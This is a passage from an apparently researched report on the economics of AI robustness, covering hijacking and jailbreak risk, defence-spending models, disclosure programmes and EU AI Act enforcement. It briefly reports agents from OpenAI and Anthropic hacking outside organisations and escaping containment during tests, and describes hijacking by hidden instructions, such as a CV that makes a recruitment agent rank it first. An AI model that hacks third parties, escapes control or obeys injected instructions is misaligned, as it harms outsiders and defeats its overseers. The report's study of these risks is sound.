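The result also depends on which two models the company is choosing between. Suppose ten attackers a month each get 15 tries and succeed as often as in the Gray Swan benchmark, and the saving is still $5,000. Choosing Luna over Sol would add about 2.4 hijacks a month, which gives a break-even loss of about $2,100 per hijack. Choosing Sonnet 5 over Opus 5 would add only about 0.4 hijacks a month, so the break-even loss would be about $12,800. The cheaper tier is therefore easier to justify when both models come from a provider that defends them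 well.

Confirmation steps and narrow permissions can reverse the answer. In the table below, the hijack rates are again 37% and 4%, and a hijack costs $10,000 without controls. Confirmation stops 80% of hijacks, and narrow permissions reduce the loss from each remaining hijack to $1,000. The last three figures are illustrative.

| Controls | Monthly loss, cheap model | Monthly loss, expensive model | Net gain from the cheap model after the $5,000 saving |
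|---|---|---|---|
| None | $37,000 | $4,000 | −$28,000 |
| Confirmation | $7,400 | $800 | −$1,600 |
| Narrow permissions | $3,700 | $400 | $1,700 |
| Both | $740 | $80 | $4,340 |

With both controls, the cheap model is the better choice. Its hijacking losses are also lower than the expensive model's without any controls, so a company that buys a robust model and then gives its agent every permission may have done better to spend the money on controls. If the ten attacks are independent, even the expensive model has about a 34% chance of being hijacked at least once in a month.

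Confirmation takes little staff time in this example. Approving 600 actions a month at 20 seconds each takes a little over three hours, or about $130 at the same wage. The bigger risk is that employees start approving requests without reading them. If confirmation stops only 30% of hijacks, the cheap model leaves the company about $18,000 a month worse off. It is therefore better to require confirmation only for a few actions, such as sending data to a new address, than for every action.

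Restricting permissions is more reliable but limits what the agent can do. A company can easily stop an agent that summarises email from sending any. It can't take payment rights from an agent whose job is to pay invoices, though it can cap the amount and restrict payments to known suppliers. A robust model is most valuable for agents that need dangerous permissions to be useful.

The cheap model can still save the deployer money when its total cost is higher, because outsiders may bear some of the harm. If the deployer bears only half of the loss, then without controls the cheap model is worthwhile for it until a hijack does about $3,000 of damage, twice the break-even point when all the damage is counted.

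## What a provider gains by investing in defence

A deployer that bears only half the harm from a hijacking may reasonably choose the weaker model. A provider faces a similar choice when deciding how much to spend on defence. Economists studied this kind of choice long before language models existed, and their theories predict that companies will spend too little when other people bear most of the harm, or when customers can't tell a robust product from a weak one. The evidence on AI providers fits this prediction fairly well, although a few companies defend against jailbreaks better than the theories predict.

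### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect information such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all. In one version of the model, spending an amount z lowers the probability of success to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. The company chooses z to minimise

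vL/(αz + 1) + z,

which is its expected loss plus the cost of defence. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. That happens when vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

if the result is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose L is $100 million for society as a whole, v is 0.5, and α is one per million dollars, so the first $1 million spent on defence halves the attacker's chance of success. The provider's spending then depends on how much of the loss it bears.

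| Share of the loss the provider bears | Provider's spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.1 million | 7% | $7.1 million |
| 10% | $1.2 million | 22% | $22.4 million |
| 2% | Nothing | 50% | $50 million |

The provider that bears 10% of the loss spends $4.8 million less on defence than one that bears all of it, and the expected harm is $15.3 million higher. Its choice is still correct by its own accounting. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) explains that L in the original model is the loss to the firm, so harm to outsiders counts only if some of the cost comes back to the firm.

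This pattern doesn't depend on the exact formula. Gordon and Loeb also analyse a version in which spending lowers the probability that an attack succeeds to v^(αz + 1). With the same inputs, the three providers would spend about $5.1 million, $1.8 million and nothing.

The two formulas give different results for systems that are almost certain to fail. If v is 0.99 and the provider bears the whole $100 million, it should spend about $9 million under the first formula and nothing under the second, in which protecting such a system costs more than it saves. The second formula better fits an open-weight developer, whose users can strip out refusal training. Such a developer may spend little on that safeguard because it considers it futile, not because it doesn't care about the harm.

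Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small amounts with no fixed cost. The provider that bears 10% of the loss gains only about $1.5 million from its defence after paying for it, so it would spend nothing if there were a fixed cost above that amount. The provider that bears the whole loss gains about $36.9 million, and would still pay for the hypothetical $10 million programme in the section on Anthropic's classifiers.

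### Adaptive attackers, catastrophes and lost customers

The dollar amounts above only illustrate the incentives, because the inputs are invented. *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of teaching slides from Colorado State University, notes that Gordon and Loeb also used no data to derive their model.

Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, but attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends their model by adding an attacker who also invests. The attacker's response could make defence worth more or less than the simple formula implies. Raising the cost of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,000 may deter a petty criminal. But AISI's testers built better tools as defences improved, and if criminals do the same, the defences a provider has already paid for will become less effective.

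Catastrophes are a more serious omission for AI. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude them because they assume that a company cares only about average losses, which is unrealistic when a single loss could be enormous. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. If a jailbroken model contributed to $100 billion of damage, a provider worth $5 billion could pay for at most 5% of it, even if a court held it fully responsible. The provider's share of the loss is therefore smallest for the largest disasters, the kind that safeguards against biological misuse are meant to prevent.

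Defences can also drive customers away. Suppose that each dollar spent on defence costs the provider another k dollars in profit from customers who leave over false refusals. The best level of spending becomes

z = (√(vαL/(1 + k)) − 1)/α.

If k is 1, the provider that bears the whole loss cuts its spending by about a third, from $6.1 million to $4 million. The one that bears 10% of the loss cuts its spending by about half, from $1.2 million to about $0.6 million. False refusals therefore cause the largest proportional cut at a provider that already had little reason to spend.

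### When attackers can choose the weakest model

An attacker who fails against one model can try another. The economist Hal Varian studies a related problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He considers computer systems that many people maintain together, where reliability depends on everyone's total effort, on the greatest single effort, or on the least. He compares the last case, the weakest link, to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

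Suppose that three providers offer equally capable models and are willing to spend $6 million, $3 million and $1 million on defence. If attackers always find the weakest model, the public is no safer when the first two spend more than $1 million. In Varian's analysis, they would cut their spending to match the third. More providers would make the public less safe, because each new one might have less to gain from defence than all the others.

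FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. That seems right about the danger to the public, but Varian's prediction that the other providers would cut their effort to match the weakest fails here. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't let their defences against jailbreaks fall to the level of Grok 4.5.

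Providers probably invest in defence partly because they have more to lose when an attacker uses their model than when the attacker uses a rival's. If Claude helps someone plan an attack, Anthropic has to answer for it, even if Grok would have helped just as easily. Attackers who need the most capable model may also have no equally good substitute for several months, and some make little effort to find another model. A provider therefore gets some benefit from its own defences even when a rival's are poor.

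Hijacking fits the weakest-link case less well. Someone who wants a particular company's login codes has to hijack an agent with access to them, so another company's weak agent doesn't help. Criminals with no particular target may prefer companies with weak agents, but that gives a deployer more reason to buy a robust model.

Research on defences is closer to Varian's case in which only the greatest effort counts, since others can copy a method once one company has developed it. He predicts that whoever has the most to gain relative to its costs will do the work while the rest save their money. Anthropic's published classifier research fits this prediction, but FAR.AI's results suggest that some rivals haven't made full use of the methods they could copy.

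### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about quality. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers at 1.5 times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

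Deployers have a similar problem judging a model's resistance to hijacking. In the example from the previous section, with ten attacks a month and a loss of $10,000 per hijack, a robust model was worth $33,000 a month more to a company than a weak one. Suppose the robust model costs the provider an extra $5,000 a month to supply. The company would gladly pay that if it could see the difference, but otherwise it will pay the same for either model and the provider of the robust one will earn $5,000 a month less. Anderson and Moore, who study the economics of computer security, describe the same problem in software, where most users can't tell what is vulnerable and developers therefore earn nothing extra for strengthening their code.

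The market for AI models hasn't collapsed like the used-car market in Akerlof's model, because buyers can judge capability, speed and price for themselves. Only qualities they can't judge, such as adversarial robustness, are likely to suffer.

Better information for customers would do less to encourage defence against jailbreaks. A shop that learned that its supplier's model gives help with pathogens when jailbroken would usually lose nothing by continuing to use it. The shop might even prefer that model if it refused fewer harmless requests.

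### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Governments can require providers or deployers to meet a minimum standard, but a weak rule aimed at the wrong company may reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a model with two companies. A general-purpose developer sets the technology's initial level of safety, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies split the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand.

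In the simplest version, the developer chooses a safety level a at a cost of a². The specialist raises it to b at a cost of (b − a)², and revenue equals b. If they split the revenue equally, then without regulation each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose that a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the companies achieve on their own. The developer can stop investing altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49. The specialist makes the whole investment and is left with a profit of 0.0049, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the legal minimum, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter.

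Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some weak requirement on the specialist alone will backfire. They also find the effect in simulations where companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one simulation, with three specialists, the rule lowered safety in two of the three fields.

Regulating both companies can have the opposite result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Under the rule, each company can invest knowing that the other must too. An informal agreement wouldn't give them that assurance, because the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 once the developer had done its part.

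These results rest on the strong assumptions that everyone can measure safety, nobody breaks the rule, and one company's work can replace the other's. Laufer and colleagues also assume that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful if they can't see it. The backfiring result also requires a developer that would invest in safety without the rule, since otherwise the developer would have no investment to cut.

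The warning therefore applies more to hijacking than to jailbreaks. Deployers want protection from hijacking and can provide some of it themselves with permissions and filters, so a rule that covered only deployers might let a provider do less. Few customers pay for resistance to jailbreaks that harm strangers, so providers make less voluntary effort that a weak rule could reduce. Providers that defend well for other reasons, such as reputation, could still cut back.

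### Hijacking: customers, contracts and insurance

If customers' losses drive spending, providers should defend better against hijacking than against jailbreaks. Results for Z.ai and Google fit this prediction. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than it refused biology questions, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Gray Swan's hijacking results after an earlier Gemini model had done badly in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. OpenAI's results don't fit, which shows that customers' losses are not the only influence on spending. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model was much easier to hijack than Claude Opus 5.

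Providers also seem to see some commercial value in hijacking resistance, judging by the scores they publish. Anthropic published a comparison with competitors in which its models did well. Lecture notes from MIT describe the "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. If sellers can prove quality cheaply, the best seller does so, and the next best follows to avoid looking average. This continues until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has something to hide.

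That process hasn't gone far with AI models, partly because each provider chooses its own tests. Until recently, according to FAR.AI, companies usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model, which doesn't help a buyer choose between providers.

Business customers don't always ask for stronger defences, either, as their demand for zero data retention from Anthropic showed. Most of their contracts with providers are private, so outsiders can't tell how often buyers insist on tests for hijacking. A large buyer could ask every bidder to run the same attacks on the same tasks, then compare the results before signing.

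Contracts also limit how much of a customer's loss the provider bears. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about what the customer has paid over the previous year. If a customer pays $60,000 a year and loses $500,000 in a hijacking, the provider owes at most 12% of the loss under such a cap, close to the 10% case in the first table. The provider might also lose the customer, but only if the customer discovers the hijacking and blames the model.

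An insurer that paid for hijackings would have a reason to find out which models are weak. But insurers can refuse to cover them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Such an exclusion gives deployers more reason to want a robust model but doesn't help them identify one.

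Akerlof's example of health insurance for older people shows why an insurer can't simply charge more. As premiums rise, the healthiest customers drop out, which raises the average cost of insuring those who remain. Deployers that give their agents dangerous permissions would likewise be the most eager to buy insurance. An insurer would need to test agents, or require certain controls, before it could set a sensible price.

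Standards might help with this. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe AIUC-1, an emerging standard for AI agents that requires continuing technical tests and plans for responding to incidents. They also designed a draft jailbreak benchmark for use with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Following that standard doesn't in itself show how often attacks succeed, so the benchmark adds a number called the resilience gap:

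resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack.

Buyers need to see both shares of safe answers as well as the gap between them. A model whose share falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, but it gives far more unsafe answers. The draft covers only open-weight models and doesn't name them, so it can't yet guide a purchase. A poor certificate could mislead buyers. Anderson and Moore warn that some schemes for evaluating software are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products picked at random.

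### Jailbreaks: lawsuits, sanctions and refusals

The victims of jailbreaks can't switch supplier, so a provider bears their losses mainly through courts, governments and bad publicity. Schneier on Security's *Information Security and Externalities* makes a similar point about software vendors, who count the cost of patches, bad press and lost sales but not the rest of the harm.

It is uncertain whether courts will hold providers liable for harm involving jailbreaks. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. If courts accept that argument, a jailbreak could reduce a provider's liability. Someone harmed by another person's jailbreak would have a harder case, because the attacker's own crime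 comes between the model's answer and the injury.

Varian finds that strict liability doesn't generally produce the right effort when reliability depends on the weakest participant. Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was, so someone who expects full compensation has no incentive to be careful. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less than a set level of care.

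If providers had to pay for every hijacking, deployers might stop limiting their agents' permissions, which is a good objection to such a rule. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because their victims can do little to protect themselves. Even for jailbreaks, a negligence rule may be easier to apply, and FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could be a starting point for defining reasonable care.

Providers take liability seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, then retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

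Governments can act against a provider faster than courts can. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

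Many of these images needed no jailbreak, so the case is better evidence about incentives than about adversarial robustness. The company acted within weeks once the failure threatened its access to whole countries. But six months later Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the pressure doesn't seem to have led to broad improvements.

Anthropic also responded to the specific failure that had led to government action. After Fable 5 was suspended over a hacking bypass, the company set up an open programme for reporting jailbreaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from these weapons is hardly less severe than the risk from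 hacking.

False refusals, however, give providers a reason to loosen their defences, and customers notice them at once. Anthropic relaxed its biology filter within about two months of Fable 5's launch and has promoted later models partly on how rarely they block harmless work. A provider hears from frustrated biologists every day but may never learn that someone used its model to prepare an attack, so even a company that cared equally about both problems would know more about the refusals.

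### Rankings and protected reporting

Public rankings can show how robust models are without relying on providers' own descriptions. They should help most with hijacking, because deployers can use the scores to protect themselves. For jailbreaks, rankings work indirectly, by embarrassing providers that score poorly or giving governments a basis for action.

A ranking also tells attackers which model to try, but this probably helps them little when they can find working techniques on public forums in about fifteen minutes, as FAR.AI says they could for some of its jailbreaks. A bigger danger is that providers will train against the published attacks and improve their scores more than their defences. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping some attacks private, as FAR.AI does.

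Providers also need to hear about the flaws that rankings miss. Barton-Cooper, who works at the research training programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, compared the ways outsiders could report a jailbreak in August 2026.

| Provider | How an outsider could report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for weapons; open programme for hacking | Weapons programme requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement; hacking programme is unpaid and covers only Fable 5 |
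| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons | Requires acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback forms inside the product | Nowhere to describe the method; no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated route described | Excludes jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programme |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. A company that receives such a report could test the method the same day.

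Liability may discourage providers from reading these reports. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave have warned that a written record that the provider knew of a danger could help a victim prove negligence. A negligence rule would work better if courts also treated ignoring a credible report as a failure of care. Researchers need protection too, because searching for jailbreaks usually breaks a provider's terms of use and could expose them to legal action.

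Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about some flaws, the time needed to fix them gives a provider reason to learn of them early.

The confidentiality agreements are legitimate in that publishing a working jailbreak before the provider fixes it would help attackers. But Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to discuss even flaws that have been fixed, unless they have permission. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. And each company grades the severity of its own failures, which gives it an incentive to understate them.

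Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and warn every affected company. Researchers could publish their findings after companies had a limited time to make repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. FAR.AI might gain work or influence from such a clearinghouse, but the argument for one doesn't depend on who runs it.

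The disclosure process used for software won't transfer perfectly to open-weight models, because old copies stay vulnerable however long the researcher waits to publish. A clearinghouse could still warn the companies that host the model so they can update their filters.

### What providers disclose about spending

Providers publish very little about what they spend on robustness. Anthropic has disclosed more than most, including figures for prizes, computing overhead and added staff. But outsiders would also need to know the size of its safeguards team and the cost of running its models to work out its robustness budget.

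A useful disclosure would give the number of people working on safeguards, the computing used to train and run those safeguards, and payments to outside testers. It would separate work on jailbreaks and hijacking from other safety research, since a company could otherwise report a large total while spending little on either. Because some defence costs are fixed, it should report spending both in dollars and as a share of revenue.

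Such figures would help to test the theory in this section. The Gordon–Loeb formula can be reversed to estimate the loss that a provider acts as if it would bear:

L = (αz + 1)²/(vα).

With the values used earlier, spending $3 million would imply a private loss of $32 million, or about a third of the $100 million loss to society. Estimating v and α for a real provider would require testing its model before and after it paid for a known improvement.

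## The EU AI Act's duties for model providers

A provider that expects to bear only a third of the harm from a failure will spend too little to prevent one. A government can make it liable for more of the harm or require it to take a certain amount of care. The European Union has mostly done the latter. It shelved planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable, as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports. Its AI Act, agreed in 2024, instead requires developers of the most advanced models to test them against attack and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. But the Act doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand, or for how long.

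### Articles 55 and 15

Article 55 covers what the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*), and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

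A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include biological and chemical incidents and hacking, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A jailbreak that gets a model to help with a pathogen clearly fits this definition, but a hijacking that exposes one company's login codes probably doesn't, unless the same attack works on thousands of companies. Article 55 therefore applies most clearly to jailbreaks, which providers have the least commercial reason to spend money preventing.

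Article 15 fits hijacking better. It covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The duty falls on whoever builds the system, often a deployer using another company's model. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". An applicant who hides instructions in a CV to make a recruitment agent rank it first seems to be such a third party. The wording applies less clearly to someone who jailbreaks a system they have permission to use.

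Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity its builder tested it for. But Article 15 doesn't prescribe a common test, so a buyer may not be able to tell which of two hiring tools a dishonest applicant could fool more easily. Article 15 does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, which could eventually make such comparisons possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles' provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

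Article 15 also won't apply for some time. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 probably won't cover a shop's customer-service agent. The shop must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but that duty doesn't protect the agent from hijacking.

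### The compute threshold and its exceptions

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission sets a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for counting a model that can generate language as general-purpose.

The formula from the section on public weights, 6 × parameters × tokens, roughly indicates which models qualify. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23, so that model is general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for their study of data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22 and would fall below both thresholds.

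At the computing prices that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, 10^25 operations cost roughly $30 million to $40 million. A company is unlikely to spend that much by accident, but the price will fall. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, but warned in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

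The threshold can also miss a dangerous model. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so it is not presumed to pose a systemic risk, however good it is at hacking. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert by simple majority, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Conversely, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

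The Act partly exempts open-source releases. Their developers needn't write the technical documentation for regulators or the information for companies that build on the model, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the exemption has conditions and doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't free a large developer from adversarial testing.

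Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly exempt too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning a model gives a company all the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases. This is sensible for a shop that adapts a model to its product catalogue. But someone who spends less than $200 removing a model's refusals and posts the result is also unlikely to count as an exceptional case, although that change matters far more for safety.

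### Three hypothetical providers

Suppose one company offers a closed frontier model, another publishes the weights of a large model, and a third publishes the weights of a small one.

| | Closed frontier model | Large open-weight model | Small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 5 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required | Required |
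| Documents for regulators and companies building on the model | Required | Required | Exempt if the release meets the open-source conditions |
| Adversarial testing and risk mitigation | Required | Required | Only if the Commission designates the model |
| Effect of a recall | Stops all use through the provider's service | Stops new official downloads, not existing copies | Stops new official downloads, not existing copies |

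The closed provider has all the duties, but it can also use every layer of defence described in the first section. If the provider ignored a credible report of a jailbreak that worked on most requests about biological weapons, the Commission would have a fairly simple case that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

A large open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one but fewer ways to meet them. Users can remove the model's refusals, so measuring how often it refuses harmful requests won't show how dangerous it is after that change. The developer would have to test an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and show that even this version adds little danger. If the altered copy is too dangerous, the developer can filter its training data and train again, or keep the weights private. Article 55 could therefore be stricter in practice for open-weight developers than for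 closed ones, although the Commission has not yet addressed this reading in a published decision.

The small open-weight developer has no duty to test for attacks. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, since a small model usually has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, but less so for hijacking, where the damage depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do. A small model with access to a company's inbox can leak a login code as easily as a large one.

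A recruitment firm that builds a hiring system on the small model will have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, but the model's developer will still have no testing duty. Laufer and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement. In their economic model, a weak rule that applies only to the specialist, here the recruitment firm, can lead the developer to do less.

### What the Code of Practice adds

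Article 55 does not define adequate testing or mitigation. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote for the Commission, gives more detail. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show compliance by other means.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each provider writes a framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards it would need at each level, and the point at which it considers a risk acceptable. Before releasing a model, the provider identifies the possible systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

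The safeguards must be robust enough for the way the provider releases the model, including against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning. The chapter gives familiar methods as examples, including filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and releasing it in stages. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate for any of them.

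Providers should also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if they can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. The comparison requires detailed knowledge of the older model, so a provider will usually choose one of its own. This avoids repeated work but doesn't show whether a rival's model is harder to break.

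The Commission could use a more general passage to demand more. It says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. If two companies stop an attack that still works on a third, the Commission could argue that the third has fallen behind it. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is based on similar reasoning. The chapter also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, so a provider can't claim that it had to block every biology question.

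In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |

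Signing the safety chapter is weak evidence that a company's models are robust. All four companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard had signed it, yet Google's and SpaceXAI's flagships did far worse than the other two companies' in July 2026. FAR.AI ran its tests just before the Commission could enforce the law, so the results show what companies did when they faced no penalty for breaking the rules. Repeating the tests in mid-2027 would be a better test of the Act.

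### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

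The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets. In one, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The Office sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the early requests had little to do with robustness. Arab48 reports that some requests went to Chinese companies, which the Commission hasn't named.

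The first serious cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not fined either company.

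Nobody had jailbroken or hijacked these agents, so the cases concern containment rather than adversarial robustness, but they could still affect robustness. The Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers a model during testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's market. If that view prevails, the Commission would have a stronger basis for acting before release, when it can still keep an open-weight model from spreading.

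Accounts of the Act's first four months of enforcement don't name any provider that changed its safeguards because of the Act. Regnier said the rules had already made companies hand over information, but gave no details. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and has not published the answers. The best-documented recent improvement, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, followed American export controls. Providers may have quietly strengthened their safeguards before enforcement began, but outsiders can't distinguish those changes from improvements the providers would have made anyway.

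### How much the duties change incentives

Fines can make neglecting these duties expensive. A provider with €20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to €600 million, far more than the hypothetical $10 million defence programme in the section on Anthropic's classifiers. For providers with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of their revenue. For a company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, that would be roughly 15% of a year's sales.

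In the Gordon–Loeb example from the previous section, the provider that bore 10% of the $100 million loss spent $1.2 million on defence, and attackers had a 22% chance of success. If that provider also expected a successful attack to bring $20 million in fines, it would spend about $2.9 million and the attackers' chance would fall to about 13%. The $20 million fine is hypothetical, but a fine much smaller than the total harm can more than double a provider's spending if the provider expects to pay it.

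The Commission fines providers for breaching their duties, and a successful attack doesn't prove a breach. A company whose tests and safeguards met the required standard might owe no fine, even after a disaster. This resembles the negligence rule that Varian recommends, which works only if companies know how much care is enough. If the standard is unclear, cautious companies may overspend on paperwork, and careless ones may bet that the Commission can't prove a breach.

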